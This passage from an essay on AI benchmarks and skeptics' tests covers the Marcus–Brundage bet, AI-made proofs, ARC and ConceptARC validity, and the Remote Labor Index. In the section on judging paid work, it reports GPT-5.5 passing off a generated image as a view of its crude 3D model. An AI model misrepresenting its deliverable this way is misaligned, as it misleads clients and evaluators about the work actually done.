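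It is doubtful whether models can learn "almost any" game. Unlike the ARC games, many commercial games require quick reactions in a three-dimensional world, or talking to characters and remembering what they said ten hours earlier. However, a model would need to learn only the basics, and would have a few hours to do so. The judges could settle the question fairly easily by choosing a dozen newly released games of different kinds and giving them to the model and to people who had never played them.

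### Legal briefs and bug-free code

Invented cases in the legal briefs are easy to detect because software can look up every case cited. Judging whether a brief is cogent and persuasive is harder and requires lawyers, who would ideally compare it with human briefs without knowing which was which. One commenter who was otherwise pessimistic about the bet thought AI might manage the legal briefs and the obituaries if it got feedback on its mistakes from a separate program before anyone saw the answer.

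The terms don't specify how often an AI has to succeed. A reader pointed out that a single brief without invented cases could be a fluke. A system that invents a case in one brief out of ten would have a 90% chance of passing if the judges asked for one brief, but only about a 12% chance if they asked for 20 and allowed no mistakes.

The code task requires very high reliability. If bugs are scattered at random, a system that averages one per 10,000 lines has only a 37% chance of writing 10,000 lines without any. To have a 90% chance, it must average no more than about one per 95,000 lines. A system can test and correct its code, but testing can't prove that no bugs remain. Few human programmers would promise that a program of that length had no bugs, so if the judges read "bug-free" literally, the task is among those that exceed what experts can do.

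The number of lines is also a poor measure of difficulty. An operating system kernel is much harder to write than a copy of a blogging site, as another reader noted, and 10,000 lines of a compact programming language can do far more than 10,000 lines of a wordy one.

In November 2026 a mathematician released a proof of about 17 million lines, made with Anthropic's model Claude. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. AI can evidently help produce very long texts in which every line has to be right. But a Lean proof has an exact goal, the statement of the theorem, and the software reports immediately if the proof fails to reach it. A non-expert who wants an app for a dental practice can't give such an exact goal, and part of the job is finding out what they want.

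The best models still fail often on less tidy work. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, including 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. The benchmark's problems may be harder than the ones the judges choose, so the score doesn't settle whether models can do the task, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "reliably" in the task.

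### Books and screenplays

The evidence is weakest for the Pulitzer and Oscar tasks. The nearest thing to a test is in *hurtling through 2026*, a mid-2026 review of AI capabilities. Its high standard for creative work required a model to make one of two games from a one-paragraph prompt: an original text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as the admired *Counterfeit Monkey*, or a visual novel decidedly better than *Long Live the Queen*. Two leading models that the reviewer consulted agreed that AI had pretty clearly not reached this standard. Such a game is a different kind of writing from a prize-winning book, and arguably a lower bar.

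The same review mentions visual novels on sale that their makers advertise as almost entirely made by AI. The reviewer suspected that most had needed human revision beyond a single prompt. The judges will have a similar problem, because they can't tell from a finished manuscript how many drafts a person rejected or who thought of the ending.

One reader of the bet proposed a blind test. Judges would read and sort unfamiliar books or screenplays, and the AI would pass if they put one of its texts with the human award winners. That would prevent prejudice against machines, but the test would need a limit on the number of entries, because a million dollars of compute can produce a great many novels. An editor who read hundreds of them and submitted the best would be doing some of the work, and the task allows little or no human involvement.

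Non-fiction raises another difficulty, because Pulitzer-winning books often depend on unscanned archives and interviews with reluctant sources. A screenplay is simpler to produce, but people usually judge one after it has been made into a film, and the panel would have to judge the script alone.

### Turning proofs into code

Mathematicians write journal proofs for readers who can fill in the gaps. Before a computer can check such a proof, someone has to formalize it, which means writing out each step in a language like Lean. The bet's original wording covered "arbitrary" proofs. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, raised concerns, and Marcus and Brundage softened the wording after a discussion with Davis, who had framed the task.

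The amended test uses 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the AI must succeed on all 20. The proofs may rely only on theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics, or ones that someone can trace back to those libraries by reading a limited, not yet specified, number of extra pages. Without this restriction, a short paper could require the AI to formalize decades of earlier work first.

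AI has since done work of that larger kind. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of agents formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

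People directed the agents in both projects. This matters less here than for the prize-level tasks, because the only limit on human involvement in the formalization task is the general ceiling of ten person-weeks. One researcher working for 11 days is well within that ceiling, and the classification project would also fit if about three people worked on it throughout. In the test itself, however, the ceiling would have to cover all 20 papers, or half a person-week each.

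A perfect score on 20 papers is still hard to get. A system that succeeds with 95% of papers has a 36% chance of getting all 20, and one that succeeds with 99% has an 82% chance. Some of the papers might also be wrong. Axiom Math's agents found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments for the classification, and the judges would have to decide whether a repaired proof counts as a converted one. Someone would also have to check that each formal statement means the same as the one in the paper, which is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem but may require a specialist for an obscure result.

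Even so, Brundage is probably most likely to win this task. The published projects were much larger than anything in the amended test, and nothing suggests that short papers on well-covered topics would be harder. Litt has also become less skeptical. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he conceded a separate bet about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal.

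### Discoveries

In 2024, the discovery task looked like one of the tasks on Marcus's list that models were least likely to complete. Two results from the autumn of 2026 have made the outcome uncertain.

The first concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem in which the solver must choose true or false for each of *n* variables so that a list of short conditions all hold. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that any general method needs time that grows exponentially with *n*. Computer scientists had assumed it in many proofs that other problems are hard. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-made refutation, with a proof checked in Lean. Anthropic presented its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

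The second is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the 17-million-line Lean proof of it on November 20. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified the next day that the code proves the hypothesis. The proof has no accompanying paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

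According to Torres's summary of the reporting, the work took months of repeated guidance from an expert. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he started the search with an easier case, then moved it to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Still, it would be hard to describe his role as little or no human involvement. Months of full-time work could also exceed ten person-weeks, or a little over two months for one person.

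The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis fits the terms better than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though the Riemann hypothesis is far more famous. An AI found the refutation's central idea alone, if Anthropic's account is complete. The refutation also overturned an assumption researchers had relied on, which is closer to the usual meaning of "paradigm-shifting" than confirming a conjecture most of them believed. People could also use the result quickly, and Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, notes that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The Riemann proof may contain ideas that change number theory, but extracting them from the code could take years, and the judges have to decide sooner than that.

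People had posed both problems long before any AI solved them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) argues that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret the results. That describes the Riemann proof well. It is less true of much of OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt, though someone at OpenAI had chosen the problems. Few of these results would qualify if the judges think that to "come up with" a discovery includes finding the question, but several could if they think a one-line request is little human involvement.

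They also have to decide whether mathematics counts, since there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics or computer science. "Nobel-caliber" could refer only to a discovery's importance, in which case solving a famous problem that had been open for 167 years would qualify. On a stricter reading, the discovery has to be about the natural world. VentureBeat lists a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity among November's AI results. But a proof checker can't establish whether such a theory describes the universe correctly, and physicists are unlikely to agree on that by the end of 2027.

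A reader of the bet suggested that a specialized system like AlphaFold, whose developers had just won a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, could complete the task. The prize went to people because they had designed the system and decided what to use it for. Marcus and Brundage wrote the task two months after that award, so they presumably didn't think AlphaFold had already completed it.

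People are also beginning to dispute who deserves credit for a model's results. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Boykey Sidley (2026) writes in *Farewell Nobel* that a whistleblower then challenged the company over its use of data. Any panel measuring human involvement will want to know exactly what a model received before it answered, and companies don't usually publish that.

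### Tasks beyond most people

Several readers told Marcus in 2024 that he had made the bet too easy for himself. Hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-caliber book, let alone a screenplay and a scientific discovery of the same standard, so an AI that could do so would be well past ordinary human intelligence. The criticism returned in September 2026. After Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, Marcus answered that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions, and pointed to the ten tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accused him of moving the goalposts to requirements that look more like superintelligence.

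Marcus published his 2024 list 20 months before GPT-6 Astra's release, so he did not make the tasks harder in response to that model. The 2024 list is harder than the 2022 one, though. An AI that could follow films, understand novels and formalize proofs would have won Musk the first bet but would be five tasks short of winning the second.

Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be *strong evidence* of generality, but not that a lower score would be evidence against it. An ordinary adult might manage only four, and nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. If Brundage loses because no AI can write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, that will be very weak evidence that AI isn't general. An inability to follow a film would be much stronger evidence. Marcus's reply to Huang was fair about the easier tasks, if AI really can't do them.

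The objection also doesn't make the bet unfair. Brundage chose to accept it, at odds of ten to one against himself.

### Forecasts and what would decide the bet

In January 2025, forecasters gave Brundage little chance. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 of them put Marcus's chance of winning at 83% and Brundage's at 17%. If they were right, Brundage's side of the bet would lose an average of $16,260:

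0.17 × $2,000 − 0.83 × $20,000 = −$16,260.

The forecast is nearly two years old and predates all the mathematical results above, so it records early expectations rather than a current estimate. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's earlier tasks before 2030, with 99% for answering questions about a novel and 90% for formalizing arbitrary proofs. They evidently thought AI would do the kinds of tasks on the 2022 list, but not eight of the ten by 2027.

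Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. In September 2026 he said that none of the tasks had been solved, which implies that he thinks his prediction was correct.

His statement and the autumn's results can both be accurate, because nobody has run the tests. No panel has given an AI 20 papers, a new film or a dozen new games under the bet's conditions. The autumn's results also came from more than one model. The AGI Society points out that an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the Navier–Stokes proof, while Astra formalized and verified it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also came from internal models. The bet permits more than one system, but the judges will have to decide how many models, from how many companies, can be combined before the result stops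 being evidence of generality.

Brundage can win the bet if an AI fails two of the ten tasks, but not if it fails all three prize-level tasks (the book, the screenplay and the discovery). Of these three, only the discovery has serious evidence that AI can do it. If the judges accept the discovery and reject the other two, the AI would have to complete all seven remaining tasks for Brundage to win, including writing a 10,000-line program without bugs.

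## Whether the tests measured what was claimed

The Marcus–Brundage bet will settle whether AI can do certain tasks, but most skeptics' tests were also meant to find out whether models can reason, plan or form concepts. Nobody can observe these abilities directly, so testers have to infer them from scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about such an ability. A spelling test read out over a bad telephone line has low construct validity, because the scores depend on hearing as well as spelling.

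### How researchers check a test

Psychologists developed several ways to check tests of traits such as personality. They look at whether the questions cover the whole trait, whether scores predict how people do outside the test, and whether scores agree more closely with other tests of the same trait than with tests of different traits.

Designers of AI benchmarks often skip these checks. Bean's team of 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, 32% compared models with people, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These figures are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper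 agreed only moderately.

The choice of questions can limit what a score means even when every question is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition whose questions use numbers that are easy to work with because calculators are banned. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it would do with harder numbers.

Chollet's puzzles met these standards better than most benchmarks because he defined intelligence first and tried the puzzles on people. The prompts that Marcus and Davis wrote for GPT-3 had no human baseline.

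A benchmark may clearly define what it is meant to test and still measure something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. The rankings from two benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, often agreed no more closely than those from a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. One widely used test of social bias produced rankings closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias tests.

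Desai and colleagues infer that these benchmarks may not measure distinct abilities. But the largest open model they tested had over a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, and large models tend to do better at nearly everything. Scores could therefore rise together even if the benchmarks measure different abilities, just as height and vocabulary rise together among children aged five to fifteen. The skeptics' altered problems avoid this difficulty because a model's score on them can be compared with its own score on the originals. GPT-4's general ability, for example, was the same whether the Blocksworld problems were ordinary or disguised.

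### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is supposed to reveal. A model's score is evidence of its competence, but a model can score low despite having the ability or score high without it.

A model may fail a test for reasons other than a missing ability, such as the format, the wording or a lack of memory. Some of Apple's river crossing puzzles were impossible to solve, and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on whether the harness preserved its memory. To attribute a failure to a missing ability, a tester has to remove the other possible causes and see whether the model still fails. Kambhampati's group did this when it gave GPT-4 a dictionary for the disguised planning problems.

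A model may succeed because it found a shortcut, because its training data contained the questions, or because its developers trained it on very similar questions. The Winograd schemas showed that even experts can misjudge what a task requires. New questions can rule out memorized answers, but a shortcut may work on them too. Asking how the solver got the answer is one way to detect a shortcut.

### The ConceptARC puzzles

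Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, pointed out that solving one ARC puzzle is weak evidence that the solver has the concept behind it. So they chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and made ten easy puzzles for each, with three test grids per puzzle, or 480 grids in total. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver has to keep only objects of the same shape, and in another, compare the two halves of a grid. Someone who can solve most of the puzzles for a concept probably has that concept.

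People averaged about 91% across the concepts, with three tries at each grid. GPT-4 averaged 19%, and its score on its best concept (33%) was far below people's score on their worst (83%). The final sample of 415 people excluded 67 others who had given nonsensical explanations or failed very simple puzzles, which probably raised the human average a little.

The brute-force program that won the 2020 ARC contest averaged 51% on ConceptARC, but few people would say it understood concepts such as sameness. A middling score is therefore poor evidence that a system has the concepts being tested, even though ConceptARC includes ten puzzles for each one.

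### Right answers from unintended rules

Two years later, OpenAI's o3 matched people on the same puzzles. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule as well as produce the grid. The team, which included Mitchell and Moskvichev, then classified each rule by hand as intended if it used the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, or incorrect if it didn't fit them.

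In one puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row. The models received each color as a digit. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often and return the second smallest. If the row is `2 5 8`, this rule and the intended one both give 5. But if the row is `2 8 5`, the middle digit is 8 and Claude's rule still gives 5.

The table shows the models' results on text, with medium reasoning effort and the option to run programs. The human rules come from the 2023 study, in which people saw colored pictures. All scores are for a single try, so the human score is below 91%.

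| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns are shares of the correct grids. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can substantially overestimate a model's grasp of the concepts.

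The size of the gap is uncertain because the team couldn't classify nearly a fifth of the human rules. Without those, the human figure is 9%. If all of them were wrong, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since people who describe a rule badly may still have the right idea. If only correct grids with an intended rule count as successes, o3 succeeded on 55% of all the test grids and people on between 54% and 68%.

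The models also received digits where people saw colors. Digits have an order and colors don't, so people given digits might use their order too. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. But ARC Prize also gives models digits, so even with this objection, it remains doubtful that a high ARC score shows humanlike concepts.

It is also uncertain whether the models used the rules they stated. In over 90% of the cases the team examined, the grid matched the stated rule, so the rules were probably related to the answers, but a model could still have found the answer first and the rule afterward. The rules also varied from run to run. When the team ran 48 test grids three times, a model's rule fell into the same class every time for only about 55% of the grids.

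Unintended rules often led to wrong answers. Beger's percentages imply that o3 produced the correct grid 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. A model that relied heavily on unintended rules would therefore be unlikely to score much above 75%. Later models scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-2, which is better evidence that they used the intended rules than o3's score was for o3, unless they had learned shortcuts that also work on the hidden puzzles.

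### Right rules behind wrong answers

When Beger's team gave the models the same puzzles as pictures, accuracy fell sharply. Without programming tools, o3 got 5.6% of the grids right. With tools, it got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini got only 5.8% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could state the intended rule and still produce the wrong grid.

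Mitchell (2023) reported in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that a version of GPT-4 that accepted images did substantially worse than the text version. She saw this as further evidence of a large gap in abstract reasoning between people and AI. The later result suggests that poor vision can cause part of such a gap.

### Solving the same puzzle ten times

A solver that has found a rule should be able to apply it repeatedly. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts and used it to make 1,600, each with ten test grids. They tested eight openly available reasoning models, which are weaker than the best commercial ones. The best of the eight, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

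If the model had an independent 63% chance on every grid, it would get all ten right in about 1% of puzzles, so scattered luck can't explain its score of 23%. But that score could understate how many rules it understood. A model that always knew the rule but had a 10% chance of a copying mistake on each grid would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues checked by hand that each rule could be worked out from the examples, but they didn't give the puzzles to people, so there is no human score for comparison.

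The eight models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC puzzles and 31% on the new ones. The originals had been public since 2023, so part of the difference may come from the models having seen them in training. The new puzzles may also be harder. In the new counting puzzles, for example, the solver has to draw the count as colored stripes over the original grid, while the older ones usually required a simple bar.

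### Knowledge coverage

Keeping the test puzzles secret protects against memorized answers, but it may no longer be enough. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that how well AI systems reason depends on how much relevant material was in their training data, and that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in the same way. If the hidden puzzles are very similar to the public ones, a company can raise its score by training on the public ones and others like them, without seeing the hidden set.

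The evidence came from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's prompt contained grids of digits and didn't mention ARC or colors, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC uses for those digits. The model's training data must have included a lot of ARC material for it to recognize the format from digits alone. ARC Prize couldn't determine whether Google had included this material on purpose or how much it had helped, since knowing the colors isn't enough to solve a puzzle.

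Beger's team roughly estimated how much familiarity helps by replacing each digit with a symbol, such as `!` for 0 and `?` for 1, and giving the public puzzles to GPT-5.2. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The symbols contain the same information, so a solver that had worked out the general rules should have done as well. Some of the drop may be because symbols are harder for a model to read than digits. Even so, GPT-5.2 kept about four-fifths of its score on ARC-AGI-1 and two-thirds on ARC-AGI-2, so most of its success didn't depend on the familiar digits.

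Humans also practice. The people who tried ConceptARC had two practice puzzles with unlimited attempts, and they had spent their lives looking at objects and counting things. A driving test is still valid when learners prepare for it. Practice makes the result misleading only if the skill doesn't carry over, as when a learner memorizes the test route and can't drive anywhere else.

This is a good defense of the claim that models can solve such puzzles. It is a weaker defense of the claim that they learn as efficiently as people, because two practice puzzles are far fewer than the hundreds OpenAI used to train its first version of o3. But a child's years of seeing and handling objects are also a kind of training, and we have no common unit for comparing them with a model's training data. This makes it hard to use Chollet's notion of efficiency to compare the two.

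No success could count against the coverage argument if the only sign that a model's training covered an area is that the model does well there. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 came close to an independent test, and models nearly reached the maximum score within six months. The models may have learned to handle unfamiliar games in general, or companies may have trained them on many similar games. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what was in the training data.

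### Puzzles and paid work

If high puzzle scores reflect a general ability, models with higher scores should also be more useful elsewhere. The Remote Labor Index is one way to check this. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) to measure how much remote work AI can automate. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000.

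In one project, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and in another, a client wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree care company. The AI gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

The best system scored 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects, in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% within eight months. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or 99 projects, in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

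Scores on puzzles and on paid work both rose steeply, but a model's score on one is a poor predictor of its score on the other.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 41.3% |

Opus 4.8 could hardly play the games, yet it completed more than three times as many projects as the best system of October 2025. Astra, using its own memory features, nearly reached the maximum score on the games, and Fable 5.2 scored about the same. Yet Fable 5.2 completed twice as many projects as Astra. The game scores didn't reflect this difference, partly because both were already near the maximum.

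Models also did much better on the static puzzles than on paid work. Gemini 3 Deep Think passed the average human score on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, when the best published result on the Remote Labor Index was still no higher than about 4%. The puzzle score was therefore a poor guide to how much freelance work AI could do then.

Scores on the index rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, but not only because the models improved. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models a better set-up, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticized the work. A failure on the index may also have little to do with reasoning, because a model can understand what a client wants and still use animation software badly.

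Judging the work is difficult as well. The Center tried an AI judge, which accepted two to three times as many projects as people did for the two newest models assessed. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator and presented it as a view of its 3D model, which was crude. An evaluator had to open the 3D model to notice.

The length of a project also didn't predict whether an AI would succeed. Models took minutes to finish some work that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

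*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller check of six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although GPT-6.2 had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. These results support ARC Prize's decision not to count a top score as AGI.

### What each test could establish

The main tests differ in how much one can infer from a failure or a success.

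| Test | Skeptical claim or assumption | What failure showed | What success showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | A machine needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to | Early systems couldn't handle new sentences | A model can do this without the broad common sense the designers had in mind |
| Marcus and Davis's prompts | Models have no reliable grasp of everyday situations | A particular model made mistakes on prompts chosen to be hard | Later models can avoid those mistakes |
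| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Models can't work out unfamiliar rules | Early models couldn't solve the puzzles as text, partly because they misread large grids | Models can find new rules in a familiar type of puzzle |
| Mystery Blocksworld | Models plan by relying on familiar words | GPT-4 depended on the wording | Later models can plan when the names are random |
| Apple's four puzzles | Reasoning models have no general problem-solving skills | Models lost accuracy in long solutions, for disputed reasons | Long solutions to related tasks show that the limit wasn't permanent |
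| ARC-AGI-3 | Models need far more moves than people to learn a new game | Models with little memory couldn't work out the games | Models with memory can learn small, predictable games in fewer moves than people |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | AI won't do eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027 | Failure at prize-level tasks would reveal little about generality | Eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, as both men agreed |

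The Mystery Blocksworld results are the easiest to interpret because the skeptics themselves chose to test models by changing the names. GPT-4's failure had supported their claim, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's later success counted against it.

### If no behavior could show understanding

None of these successes establishes that a model understands anything. On some views, such as Bender and Koller's view of systems trained only on text, no behavior could establish that. Someone can hold such a view consistently, but it limits what they can conclude from a test.

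Suppose that such a skeptic puts the chance that a model understands language at 10% and thinks it equally likely to pass or fail a test. The 10% has to be the average of what the skeptic would believe after each result:

10% = ½ × (chance after a pass) + ½ × (chance after a failure).

If a skeptic thinks there is a 10% chance that a model understands, and a failure on a test would lower that chance to 5%, then a pass would have to raise it above 10%. A skeptic who would dismiss any pass therefore can't cite the model's failures as evidence that it doesn't understand.

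The same skeptic can still offer tests of what models can do, as Bender and Koller did when they predicted that a text-trained system would fail a sensitive enough test. But the skeptic would have to say beforehand which test is sensitive enough.

Others think behavior alone can't settle the matter but a model's internal workings could. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the internal state of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read a puzzle's three examples, then compared these states across puzzles. In 73% of comparisons, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recoloring or moving an object, had more similar states than puzzles that required different operations. Chance would give 50%. The figure was still 72% when the team compared only puzzles that looked alike. When they grouped puzzles by the 16 intended concepts instead of by operation, it was 65%.

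This suggests that the model represents what happens to the objects as well as how the grid looks. Mondorf and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that the model uses these representations to find its answers. Researchers could test this by altering a representation and checking whether the answer changes as expected. A positive result would matter to anyone who thinks that understanding means having the right internal structure. It wouldn't persuade people who hold that meaning requires a connection to things outside the text, but they also had no reason to treat GPT-2's failure to help the castaway as evidence.

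## How the skeptics changed their views

Most skeptics accept that a model's behavior can count for or against their claims, so they had to account for the results when models passed their tests. A few changed their minds outright, but more narrowed their claims or argued that the system that passed was not the kind they had meant.

### Chollet's forecasts

When Chollet launched ARC Prize in June 2024, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years. His reasons were that leading companies had stopped publishing their best research and that language models were drawing attention and money away from other ideas. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, used the remark in October 2026 to criticize the industry's reliance on language models. By then the remark was over two years old, and Chollet's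 forecasts had changed a good deal.

François Chollet's views began to change with o3. In December 2024, he wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison 2024). He argued that o3 worked differently from ordinary language models, and he didn't withdraw his criticism of those models. Other researchers disputed his account of how o3 worked.

On January 6, 2025, Chollet posted on Bluesky that people didn't appreciate how simple the first ARC test was. He wrote that a system that failed it had almost no ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. A pass meant that the system had some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems that it has no learned skill for, but showed little about how much. His 2019 paper had suggested that a program as good at ARC as people are could learn, from a few demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally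 require humanlike fluid intelligence. So Chollet lowered his estimate of what a pass would mean. But he already knew that the test had weaknesses before o3 passed it. His team had started work on a harder version in 2021, and it published its finding about brute-force search shortly before OpenAI announced o3's score.

The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that in 2025 Chollet argued that making models larger had reached its limit as a way to achieve general intelligence, because GPT-4.5, a very large model, still scored only about 10% on the first ARC test. He credited the recent progress to test-time adaptation, methods that let a system adapt to a problem while working on it. This claim is narrower than the one he made in 2024 and fits the evidence better, but it also rules out less, since a language model that reasons at length before answering can count as adapting.

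In the same year, he shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years away to about five. If that forecast and his charge against OpenAI were both accurate, the field would have reached AGI between roughly 2020 and 2025 without the company. That is hard to believe, so the charge is better read as a complaint about the direction of research than as an estimate.

In February 2026, a month before the release of his own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, Chollet also wrote that he expected models to saturate it in "about one year". He added that scores would rise quickly if large companies targeted it directly. A Hacker News reply to the user intenex quotes the post, which answers another reader's objection that the forecast was only an offhand remark.

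OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than six months after the benchmark came out. Chollet wrote that this progress had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated", and that the new models would challenge views people had formed by using older ones. His estimate depends on the harness, since Astra came close to the maximum score only with OpenAI's memory features. Some commentators suspected that companies had targeted the benchmark, but Chollet said that he had been surprised and did not use this suspicion to defend his forecast.

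Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he again moved his AGI forecast to an earlier date, but his post about the speed of progress doesn't mention a date for AGI. Passing one benchmark early is a reason to expect AGI sooner only if the remaining problems are also easier than he had thought.

### Marcus's claim of vindication

A year before Astra, Marcus argued in his August 2025 essay *GPT-5* that OpenAI's new model was only slightly better than its competitors and failed in the same ways as earlier ones. The table compares some of his claims with what happened next.

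| Marcus in August 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Making models larger will not by itself lead to AGI | OpenAI credits Astra to pretraining, reinforcement learning and other later training, so size was not the only change |
| AI needs explicit world models, including symbolic ones, to have a real chance at AGI | Astra writes compact symbolic notes about each game and plays far better than earlier models |
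| Neural networks fail on problems unlike their training data, and the failure is "principled" | Astra learned games that it had not seen, though outsiders don't know how many similar games OpenAI used in training |
| Promises of world-changing science rarely come true | AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis 14 months later |

On the day OpenAI announced Astra, Marcus wrote that it looked "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested a genuine advance. He had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, often meeting hostility, and called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product was now making and using them.

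He has a good case that such models are useful. He had said they were needed, though many researchers disagreed, and the best player of ARC-AGI-3 turned out to write down objects, rules and plans in something like algebra. The 2025 essay asked for systems that can reason about lasting representations of the world, but didn't say that engineers had to write those representations themselves.

The case is weaker for Marcus's older view that developers must build symbolic machinery into AI systems. ARC Prize says Astra generated the notation for the games. If Astra learned to do this in training, a neural network acquired an ability that Marcus thought engineers would have to supply. That would support his view that symbols are valuable, but also his opponents' view that neural networks can learn to use them. OpenAI hasn't explained enough about Astra's design to rule out a built-in symbolic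 component, and Marcus complained that little was known about how the system worked.

He also wrote that the key question was how robust the new capability was. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended work. This prediction has held up fairly well. Astra nearly mastered the games but completed only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

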